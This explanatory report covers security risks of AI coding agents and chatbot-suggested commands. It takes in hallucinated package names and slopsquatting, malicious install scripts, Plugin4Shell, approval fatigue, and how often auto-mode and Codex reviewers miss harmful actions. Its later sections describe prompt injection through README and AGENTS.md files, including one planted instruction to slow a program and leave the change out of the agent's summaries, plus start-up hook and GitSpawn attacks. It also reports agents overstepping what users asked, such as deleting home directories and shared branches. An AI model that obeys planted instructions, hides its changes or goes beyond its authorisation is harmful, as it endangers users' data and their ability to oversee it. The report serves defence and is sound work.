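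The third protection scans scripts written in AppleScript, the Mac's automation language, for known malware, even when they run from memory without being saved as files. MacSync does most of its stealing through such a script, but the script comes from the attackers' server each time, so they can alter it whenever they like. Attackers can also use AppleScript instead of Terminal. By 12 April, The Eclectic Light Company was already reporting that people were pasting commands into Script Editor, another app that comes with macOS.

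Wardle added a paste check to BlockBlock, his free Mac security tool, a month before Apple's warning appeared. The check watches for the paste keyboard shortcut because it can't read Apple's paste events, and Wardle considers this a second-best method.

Kaspersky also suggests asking a chatbot whether a command is safe before running it, and says ChatGPT usually answers well. When Kaspersky tried this with the Atlas instructions, ChatGPT advised against following them. This check could also catch an unintentional mistake in a command, but only if the user includes enough detail about her machine in the new chat, such as where she keeps her documents.

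## Packages and install commands that the model names

A user can often work out what a command will do by reading it before pasting it, but an install command is harder to judge because most of the code it runs isn't in the command. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts her bank statements, and the model's answer begins with a line that installs a package (a bundle of ready-made code) for reading PDF files. Other people wrote that package, so she will run their code along with the model's.

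### What an install command runs

An install command starts an installer, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer looks up the package's name in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or the npm registry for JavaScript, and downloads whatever it finds there, along with any other packages it needs. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

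A package on npm can include install scripts, small programs that run during installation. Honest programmers use them to set up a package for a particular type of computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* (2026) explains that npm runs these scripts automatically and silently, with the permissions of whoever started the installation. A malicious script can therefore copy a user's files before the user's own program has started.

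OpenSourceMalware investigated a group of npm packages, downloaded about 20,000 times, that posed as helpers for programming tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Their install scripts collected the email addresses of the programmer and her colleagues, and the names of her cloud accounts and her employer's network. The rest of each package was ordinary working code, so a programmer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. An earlier package from the same account couldn't run, but its install script had already sent off the user's data by the time she saw the error message.

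### Invented package names

Sometimes a model names a package that doesn't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. Usually the installer can't find the package, and the user loses a minute or two. But if somebody has since registered the name, the installer fetches that person's code. Slopsquatting means registering such a name for a malicious package and waiting for users to install it because a model named it. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular package names.

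Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues carried out the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave programming questions to 16 models and obtained 576,000 code samples. They found package names by reading the install commands in the answers and by asking each model which packages its code needed. If a name was missing from their January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm, they counted it as invented.

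The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented an average of 5.2% of the package names they gave, and the open models invented 21.7%. These are minimum figures, because attackers could already have registered some invented names, which would then have counted as real. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Slopsquatting works only if models repeat the same invented name. To test this, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Restricting the models to their most probable words didn't make invented names less common, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer rather than a random error. But 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so an attacker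 who registered one of them would usually have reached only that model's users.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, inventing 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.02%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 fell in between. Depending on the model, 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented package.

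The commercial models had hardly improved on the best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them at 4.80%. Churilov took the names from install and import lines rather than asking the models to list them, so small differences between the two studies mean little. Churilov also didn't test agents, which may make fewer mistakes because they can search for a package before installing it.

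These rates come from a November 2026 revision, for which Churilov checked every name against the live registries. Earlier versions gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, the image-handling package Pillow loads as PIL.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that people can run on their own computers and used a classifier to judge 823 package suggestions. The classifier flagged 179 of them, including 36 for "pil". About half of the flagged suggestions, or roughly 11% of the total, were for packages that didn't exist on PyPI. The other half were for packages that existed but had details that looked suspicious. The test was small, but it suggests that models small enough for a laptop still invent more package names than the models Churilov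 tested.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of four providers. More than half of these names are one character away from a real package's name. In the 2024 study, only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. The shared names are therefore closer to the misspellings that typosquatters already look for, and an attacker could guess some of them without using a model.

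### Evidence of real attacks

The list of invented names that all the models shared was accidentally public online from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which let Churilov check whether attackers were using it. Over about six months, people registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 invented names that weren't on it, about 1% in each case. Attackers clearly didn't rush to use the list, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

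At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed. Those cases could have been ordinary typosquatting, so they don't show that attackers chose the names because of AI.

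The numbers may be low because attackers have easier methods, such as the shared chats and adverts that spread malware to Mac users. Cost isn't the reason, since Churilov spent about $1,160 on the models and publishing a package is free.

### An example of expected exposures

The number of installs that would reach an attacker can be estimated by multiplying three quantities:

expected exposures = installs × share of invented names × share of those names that an attacker holds

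The second quantity comes from the two studies, and the other two are assumptions. For the first, suppose users and agents install a million packages that models suggest.

For the third, the table uses a low and a high value. The low value, 1%, is roughly the share of invented names that anyone registered during Churilov's six-month period. It is probably too high for attackers alone, since only one of those registrations is known to have carried malware.

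The high value accounts for some names coming up much more often than others. The 104 shared names made up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions in Churilov's data, or 42%. Four of them are names that only one organisation can register. An attacker who held the other hundred would cover about 40% of the invented mentions. This is an upper limit, because PyPI blocks some of the names.

| Share of invented names | Exposures if an attacker holds 1% (assumption) | Exposures if an attacker holds 40% (assumption) |
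|---|---|---|
| 21.7% (open models, 2024 study) | 2,170 | 86,800 |
| 5.2% (commercial models, 2024 study) | 520 | 20,800 |
| 5.02% (highest rate, 2026 study) | 502 | 20,080 |
| 3.63% (lowest rate, 2026 study) | 363 | 14,520 |

The rates in the first column differ by a factor of six, while the two assumptions about the attacker differ by a factor of 40, so what attackers do matters more here than which model people use. In Churilov's data, the hundred names averaged about 26 mentions each, while names that only some of the models produced averaged fewer than two. If the registries reserved those hundred names, an attacker would have to register far more packages to reach as many people.

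*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found a similar concentration in invented names for skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. The 500 most common names accounted for 57% of invented recommendations from seven model configurations.

The example probably overstates the danger by counting every invented package name in the code as an install. Some users will notice that they have never heard of the package and look it up before installing it.

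### Training models to invent fewer names

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors in two open models. The most effective single method was further training on answers with the invented names removed. This cut a DeepSeek model's rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss few programmers would accept. Giving the model a short list of relevant real packages with each question lowered the rate only to 12.24%.

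This kind of training also relies on the registry to determine which names are real. An attacker who registers an invented name before the training data is collected could make that name look like a correct answer. Churilov's figures suggest that this is possible but rare so far.

### Unclaimed names in documentation

Unregistered package names also appear in documentation, and a coding agent may run the install commands it reads there. Claude Mythos 5 found the name for its malicious package in such a document.

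Package names that a model invents can spread through copied skill files. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (January 2026), Eriksen described registering react-codeshift, an npm name that a model had made up. By then, 237 GitHub projects contained instructions for agents to install it, because people had copied, adapted and translated the same skill files without checking the name. Eriksen's package was empty, but it soon had downloads.

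Eriksen works for the security company Aikido, which had earlier registered 14 unclaimed package names that it found in documentation and scripts. Those packages had 121,539 downloads within months. The figure may include downloads by security scanners, so it doesn't show how many people or agents followed the instructions.

A study in August 2026 came closer to measuring this. It looked at llms.txt files, which website owners publish to give AI systems a plain guide to their pages. These files are widespread. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of them, and a plugin generated two thirds of those.

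Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer files of the same kind. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that these files contained 227 install commands.

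The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which program had started the installer, which program had started that one, and so on. These programs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

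This is better evidence than a download count because it shows that the code ran and which programs were involved. But the published accounts don't state how many of the responses came from agents, or how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. A chain of processes also can't show whether a user approved the command.

The accounts disagree on some details. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a report for a Japanese security news site, gives 8,565 files, more than 237 references to unregistered names, and a first response within four minutes. It also mentions a real malicious npm package connected with Clerk, a company whose own instruction file had contained the install command. If this is correct, the researchers weren't the only ones to notice these names.

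Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told a journalist, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them." Hertz distinguishes the problem from prompt injection because a company may write the instruction honestly. The instruction becomes dangerous when someone else claims the name it refers to. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would find none in such a file.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several possible reasons for the unregistered names, including copying mistakes, packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned, and documentation that a model had written. It recommends that companies correct their files and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to carry out. Companies could correct their files quickly, and could also register the missing names themselves. Changing how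 agents treat documentation is harder, because people often want an agent to follow a supplier's installation guide.

### Removing packages and blocking names

Registries remove malicious packages when they find them or receive a report. PyPI quickly removed the Claude Mythos 5 package, but npm took much longer to remove the packages that OpenSourceMalware investigated. The first appeared in April 2026, and npm removed the group only after OpenSourceMalware reported it, in late June at the earliest.

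Removing a malicious package also doesn't stop a model from suggesting its name again. In Churilov's study, npm had put its own placeholders on 13 of the names with a history of malware, which prevents anyone else from using them. Ten such packages had disappeared from PyPI, and another attacker could claim their names unless PyPI has blocked them.

Registries can also block names in advance. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, and it treats some different spellings as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI the original list of shared names, its security staff replied that these rules left 41 of them open to registration. Reserving those 41 would take little effort, although a programmer with a legitimate use for one of the names would have to choose another.

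A harness could check that a package exists before installing it, but Spracklen and colleagues consider this ineffective because a package with an invented name will exist once an attacker has registered it. The check catches only invented names that nobody has registered yet, which are still harmless.

### Waiting periods

An installer can refuse any package version less than, say, three days old, to give security companies time to examine it. In a compromise of Axios, an npm package with about 100 million weekly downloads, the attackers published a malicious package minutes before the Axios releases that depended on it, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. A three-day wait would have blocked both the malicious package and those releases, if somebody discovered the attack in that time. The wait would delay urgent security fixes too, so users need a way to make exceptions.

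To measure a package's age, OpenSourceMalware recommends checking the date of its earliest version instead of counting versions. One of the packages that OpenSourceMalware examined came with a script for publishing the same contents under 20 version numbers, which made a new package look as if someone had maintained it for a long time.

Waiting before installing a new package doesn't help if the malware goes unnoticed or nobody acts on a warning. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of one npm package since October 2025. In February 2026, an AI agent's change to a cryptocurrency trading program added that package, which gave attackers access to users' wallets. Neither a waiting period nor a check for invented names would have caught the package, because it was real and months old.

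### Private registries

A company can run a private registry that holds only approved packages and set its installers to use nothing else. Trying to install a package whose name the model invented then produces an error, even if an attacker has registered that name on PyPI. Someone has to approve each new package and keep the registry up to date, and Spracklen and colleagues call such lists "blunt and reactive". A private registry is also of little use to someone working alone at home, who would have to judge the packages herself.

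The installer must not fall back on the public registry, because an attacker can publish a package there under the name of one that a company uses internally, and the installer may fetch that package instead. This attack is called dependency confusion. OSV's *MAL-2026-5385* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes an npm package that attempted it. The package was empty except for an install script, which sent the attacker every setting in the installer's environment, where programmers often keep access keys.

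Private registries can also hold plugins, which are add-ons for coding agents. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* advertises a registry that records which machines downloaded each version. After an attack, a company could use that record to find which machines to check, though the record wouldn't prevent an attack by itself.

### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install, so that it doesn't change unnoticed. A strict form of pinning uses a hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. Pinning protects a safe package from later changes, but it doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the model suggested it, because the user then pins the attacker's version.

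Plugins need similar protection because they run with the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) describes a way of sharing Claude Code plugins without pinning or hashes. Anyone who reinstalled a plugin got the newest code, so one malicious change would have reached everyone who installed that plugin afterwards.

Plugin marketplaces use pinning to prevent this. They review one snapshot of a plugin's code and record its hash, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked whether that was what they received. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that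 it had installed the reviewed version.

The agents installed the substituted plugin automatically, so the victim didn't have to click on anything. But the attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either by owning it or by breaking into the owner's account. The fix was one line of code that compares the installed files with the pinned snapshot and stops if they don't match.

That line has to be in the harness on the user's machine. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that no marketplace can fix the flaw and that users must update their agents. Anthropic and OpenAI had released corrected versions of Claude Code and Codex by 21 September. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot by then, and Google didn't plan one for the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Anyone who keeps using the Gemini CLI can still pin plugins, but can't rely on it to install the pinned code.

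## Asking the user before each command

A user who installs a package by hand has to type or paste the command. A coding agent can run the same command without her, so the approval prompt is usually her last chance to stop it.

### Which actions need approval

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code launched, the model could read files freely, but the harness asked the user before the model edited a file, ran a shell command or used the network. The company acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

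Some harnesses ask less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the model change any file in the project without asking. Codex also runs shell commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command needs something outside it, such as the network.

Users can change what needs approval. Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

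| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Default (manual) | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files |
| Plan | Read files and propose changes |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by another model |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with no checks |

Programmers often call the last mode "YOLO mode", and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. If an agent in this mode starts other agents, those agents also run without prompts, according to Anthropic. A user can gradually get a similar result by answering prompts with "don't ask again", which turns a single approval into a standing rule.

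The harness enforces these settings, whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic explains that a written instruction such as "don't delete anything" only influences the model. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model had ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened the conversation.

Claude Code no longer asks about each command by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless someone has set a different default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The user whose disk-cleaning script deleted her documents would now see an approval prompt only if she had chosen manual approval or if auto mode referred the decision to her.

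### What the prompt shows

For a file edit, a harness can show the old and new text side by side. For a shell command, most commercial products show only the command, on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

The command shown in a prompt may reveal little about what it will do. In manual mode, the user would have seen one prompt when the agent saved the disk-cleaning script and another when it ran the script. The first would have shown the code, including the wrong starting folder, but the second might have shown only the script's name. Zhong and colleagues note that a routine command to build a project also runs any malicious code hidden in the packages the project uses.

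Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases they studied. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the rate was 97% in figures published in August. Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

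The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check commands carefully, because most commands are probably harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them all. Another user might refuse 3% because she wanted the work done differently, and still approve every dangerous command. Codex's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, even though it can't get tired.

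Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Even careful users would probably reject a larger share of plans, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have become careless, or sensibly moved from checking every step to watching the work as a whole. Watching helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is much less useful against a deletion that takes a second.

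Users' settings are more revealing than the approval rate, which leaves out commands that run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

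### Testing users with dangerous commands

A better test of carelessness is to show people commands known to be dangerous and count how many they refuse. Anthropic hired a research company to do this with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

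About 17% of the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but about 83% of the early group missed the command while still fairly fresh, so most of the failures need another explanation. The testers may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have understood the command.

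They also had less reason to be careful than someone working on her own computer, because they worked in a test environment with files that weren't theirs. Anthropic published the results to support its change of default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

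For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

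About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they are sensibly saving their attention for the riskier requests. Anthropic's testers didn't do this reliably, although people may behave differently when their own files are at stake.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for checking commands, because a deleted folder or a copied password may leave no trace in the finished program.

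Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make programmers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more commands.

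Users might answer more carefully if they are asked fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each question, and finds that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. Anthropic first used a sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84%, and then built auto mode.

### Models that review commands

In auto mode, the harness immediately lets the model read and search files and take actions that the user's narrower rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project, since the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them.

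The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons longer about anything it flagged.

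When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode gives Anthropic back some control over authorisation, since a model it supplies now makes many of the decisions. But the model still has to judge most commands by what they are likely to do, and the user can switch auto mode off.

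In Codex's auto-review, a command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review, and a separate agent assesses requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

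The Codex reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's classifier, including the output of earlier commands and the updates the agent showed the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer still makes mistakes. The reviewer also never assesses an action that the sandbox already allows, so it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the user's work inside the project folder.

### How much automatic reviewers catch

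Anthropic often says that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project), and it set out to delete those on the shared server too.

The 83% comes from only 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that Anthropic flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

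In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is better than running with no checks, but arguably worse than manual approval for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

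*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits weren't, such as which jobs to cancel or which files to clear away. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142). Many actions never reached its classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones that did. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results.

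These tasks were deliberately hard, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But people often give vague instructions, so the results may reflect some everyday work better than results from a test with obviously dangerous commands.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a test set that OpenAI had partly generated for the purpose. Nobody seems to have tested both reviewers on the same overeager actions, so this figure doesn't show that Codex's is better.

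Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own modes, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### An example of harmful commands that get through

The number of harmful commands that run can be estimated by multiplying three quantities:

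harmful commands run = commands × harmful share × miss rate

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which ten (0.1%) are harmful. The user's miss rate, the share of harmful commands they approve, determines how many of the ten run.

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | Harmful commands run, out of 10 (assumption) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 10 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 9.5 |
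| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, on the commands shown to the testers | 11% | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, on 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81% | 8.1 |

The three results for auto mode differ because the tests used different actions. Auto mode did much better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands, but on ambiguous tasks it let through almost as many harmful actions as the testers did in their easier test.

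Automatic review could also increase the number of commands, because the agent no longer waits for the user. If the agent ran eight times as many commands and the same share were harmful, auto mode with an 11% miss rate would let through 8.8 harmful commands, slightly more than the testers did. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but doesn't say how many more commands their agents run.

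The example also shows why Anthropic accepts some misses. The classifier's quick first step alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second step raised the miss rate to 17% and cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. Over 10,000 commands, the second step would let about one more harmful command run and block about 800 fewer harmless ones.

### Accidental deletions

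On 8 December 2025, a programmer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted a Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and saved passwords. The user had asked it to clean up packages in an old project, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation Claude gave after reading the user's log. The delete command listed three project folders and then "~/", which is short for the home directory.

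The details come from the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, which includes Claude's explanation. The post doesn't show whether the user approved the command. Many commenters assumed that the user had switched off the prompts, in which case nobody approved it. If a prompt did appear, the user approved a command whose only sign of trouble was two characters at the end.

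Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* describes a similar deletion in October 2025 in which no confirmation appeared. Zhong and colleagues found a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The agent didn't mark the character as part of a name, so the shell deleted the home directory instead.

They also describe a user who turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

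Most of the 290 reports came from users' own posts and complaints, which probably overrepresent dramatic losses. Where the outcome was known, users couldn't fully recover what they lost in 40% of the reports. In 31%, recovery was easy, often because version control held an earlier copy. Version control is common for code but less so for personal documents like those the disk-cleaning script deleted.

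### Users who can't read the commands

Anthropic thought approval prompts could work in Claude Code because its average user is a programmer who can read shell commands. Many of the office workers who use Claude Cowork can't, so Anthropic had Cowork run commands in a virtual machine that limits which files they can reach, instead of relying on the user to judge each command.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that people with little or no programming experience now build complete applications by describing what they want. These users can judge whether the finished application works, but by then the agent has already run the commands. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

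People without programming experience may do better when a prompt describes consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent as it handled email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually still let through roughly 40% of these seven. Anthropic's testers did much worse, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

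Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the unwanted actions that ran were ones they had approved when asked. Fewer prompts therefore didn't lead to better decisions, although a simple account of fatigue would predict that they would.

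Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user after a command has run, when its effects are clear. A laptop's owner would understand a list of deleted documents more easily than the command that deleted them. The researchers' system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes to files separate until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could reject the changes. YoloFS still asks before a program opens sensitive files, because a user can't take back a password that the program has already read and sent away.

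## Instructions planted in files that the agent reads

An approval prompt shows the user a command but not where it came from. The agent may have worked it out from the user's request, or found it in a file, error report or web page that somebody else wrote. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it might be able to use prompt injection to get a command onto the user's computer, without breaking into the computer or contacting the user.

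### From a sentence to a command

Suppose the user who lost her documents finds a free backup program online and asks a coding agent to set it up. The agent opens the project's README, the file where programmers usually put installation instructions. One instruction is to run a script first, so the model issues a command to run it, and the harness executes that command with her permissions.

An agent that follows a README written by an honest programmer does exactly what she wanted, and it would take the same steps if an attacker had written the file.

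Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which researchers hid malicious instructions in README files. Agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases, though the usual rate may be lower. Human reviewers missed the instructions.

Programmers also write instruction files for agents, for example to explain how to run a project's tests. Codex, Cursor and several other agents look for one called AGENTS.md when a session starts. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and, since September 2026, reads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). An attacker who can write to one of these files doesn't have to disguise an instruction, because the agent reads these files for instructions.

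In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious package wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk already posed by a malicious package. OpenAI has a point, since a package that can write files could probably have altered the program itself. Using the agent mainly makes the change look like part of the agent's normal work.

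### Settings that run at start-up

Some project files can start a program without the model reading them. A project's settings can define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this, because the model doesn't decide whether the hook runs.

Claude Code asks "Do you trust this folder?" when a user opens a new project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a programmer could download a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file could contain an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, so the hook would run before the question appeared. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed something from the folder before the user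 answered.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. Anthropic advises other companies to treat a project's settings as cautiously as a request arriving from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

The fix leaves the decision to the user, who may not have looked inside the folder yet. Someone who has opened a project to work on it has a strong reason to say yes.

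In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed a group of similar flaws, which it called GitSpawn. Git, the most common version control program, has settings that can name another program to run, and coding agents call Git in the background as they start. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) explains that an attacker's program could therefore run before the model had done anything, and before any sandbox check or approval prompt. The attack worked when a user opened a project that arrived as a zip file or in a shared folder, but not when they copied the project with Git in the usual way, because Git doesn't copy those settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counted eight flaws in seven agents, four of them still unpatched when it was published.

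Those were researchers' findings, but criminals seem to have used start-up hooks too. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a post on a programmers' community site, describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that added a hook to projects' settings. The hook ran whenever someone opened the project folder or started the agent, so deleting the infected package didn't remove the malware.

### 0DIN's demonstration

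On 25 June 2026, 0DIN, a Mozilla team that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, published an attack that relied on the model following ordinary set-up steps. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, had Claude Code set up a project from a public repository that contained no malware. The agent followed the project's notes, hit an error and tried the fix that the error message suggested. That fix started a script that fetched a command from the internet and ran it. The command gave the researchers control of the machine under the programmer's account, while the programmer saw only a message that the environment was ready.

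Because the harmful part was never in the repository, an attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history.

Hall and Engelbrecht describe every file in the repository as ordinary enough to pass review. A careful reader might still have questioned a script that runs whatever it downloads, although plenty of legitimate installers do the same. A person following the notes by hand would have infected the computer too, but would have had several chances to become suspicious. Someone who hands the job to an agent gives up most of those chances.

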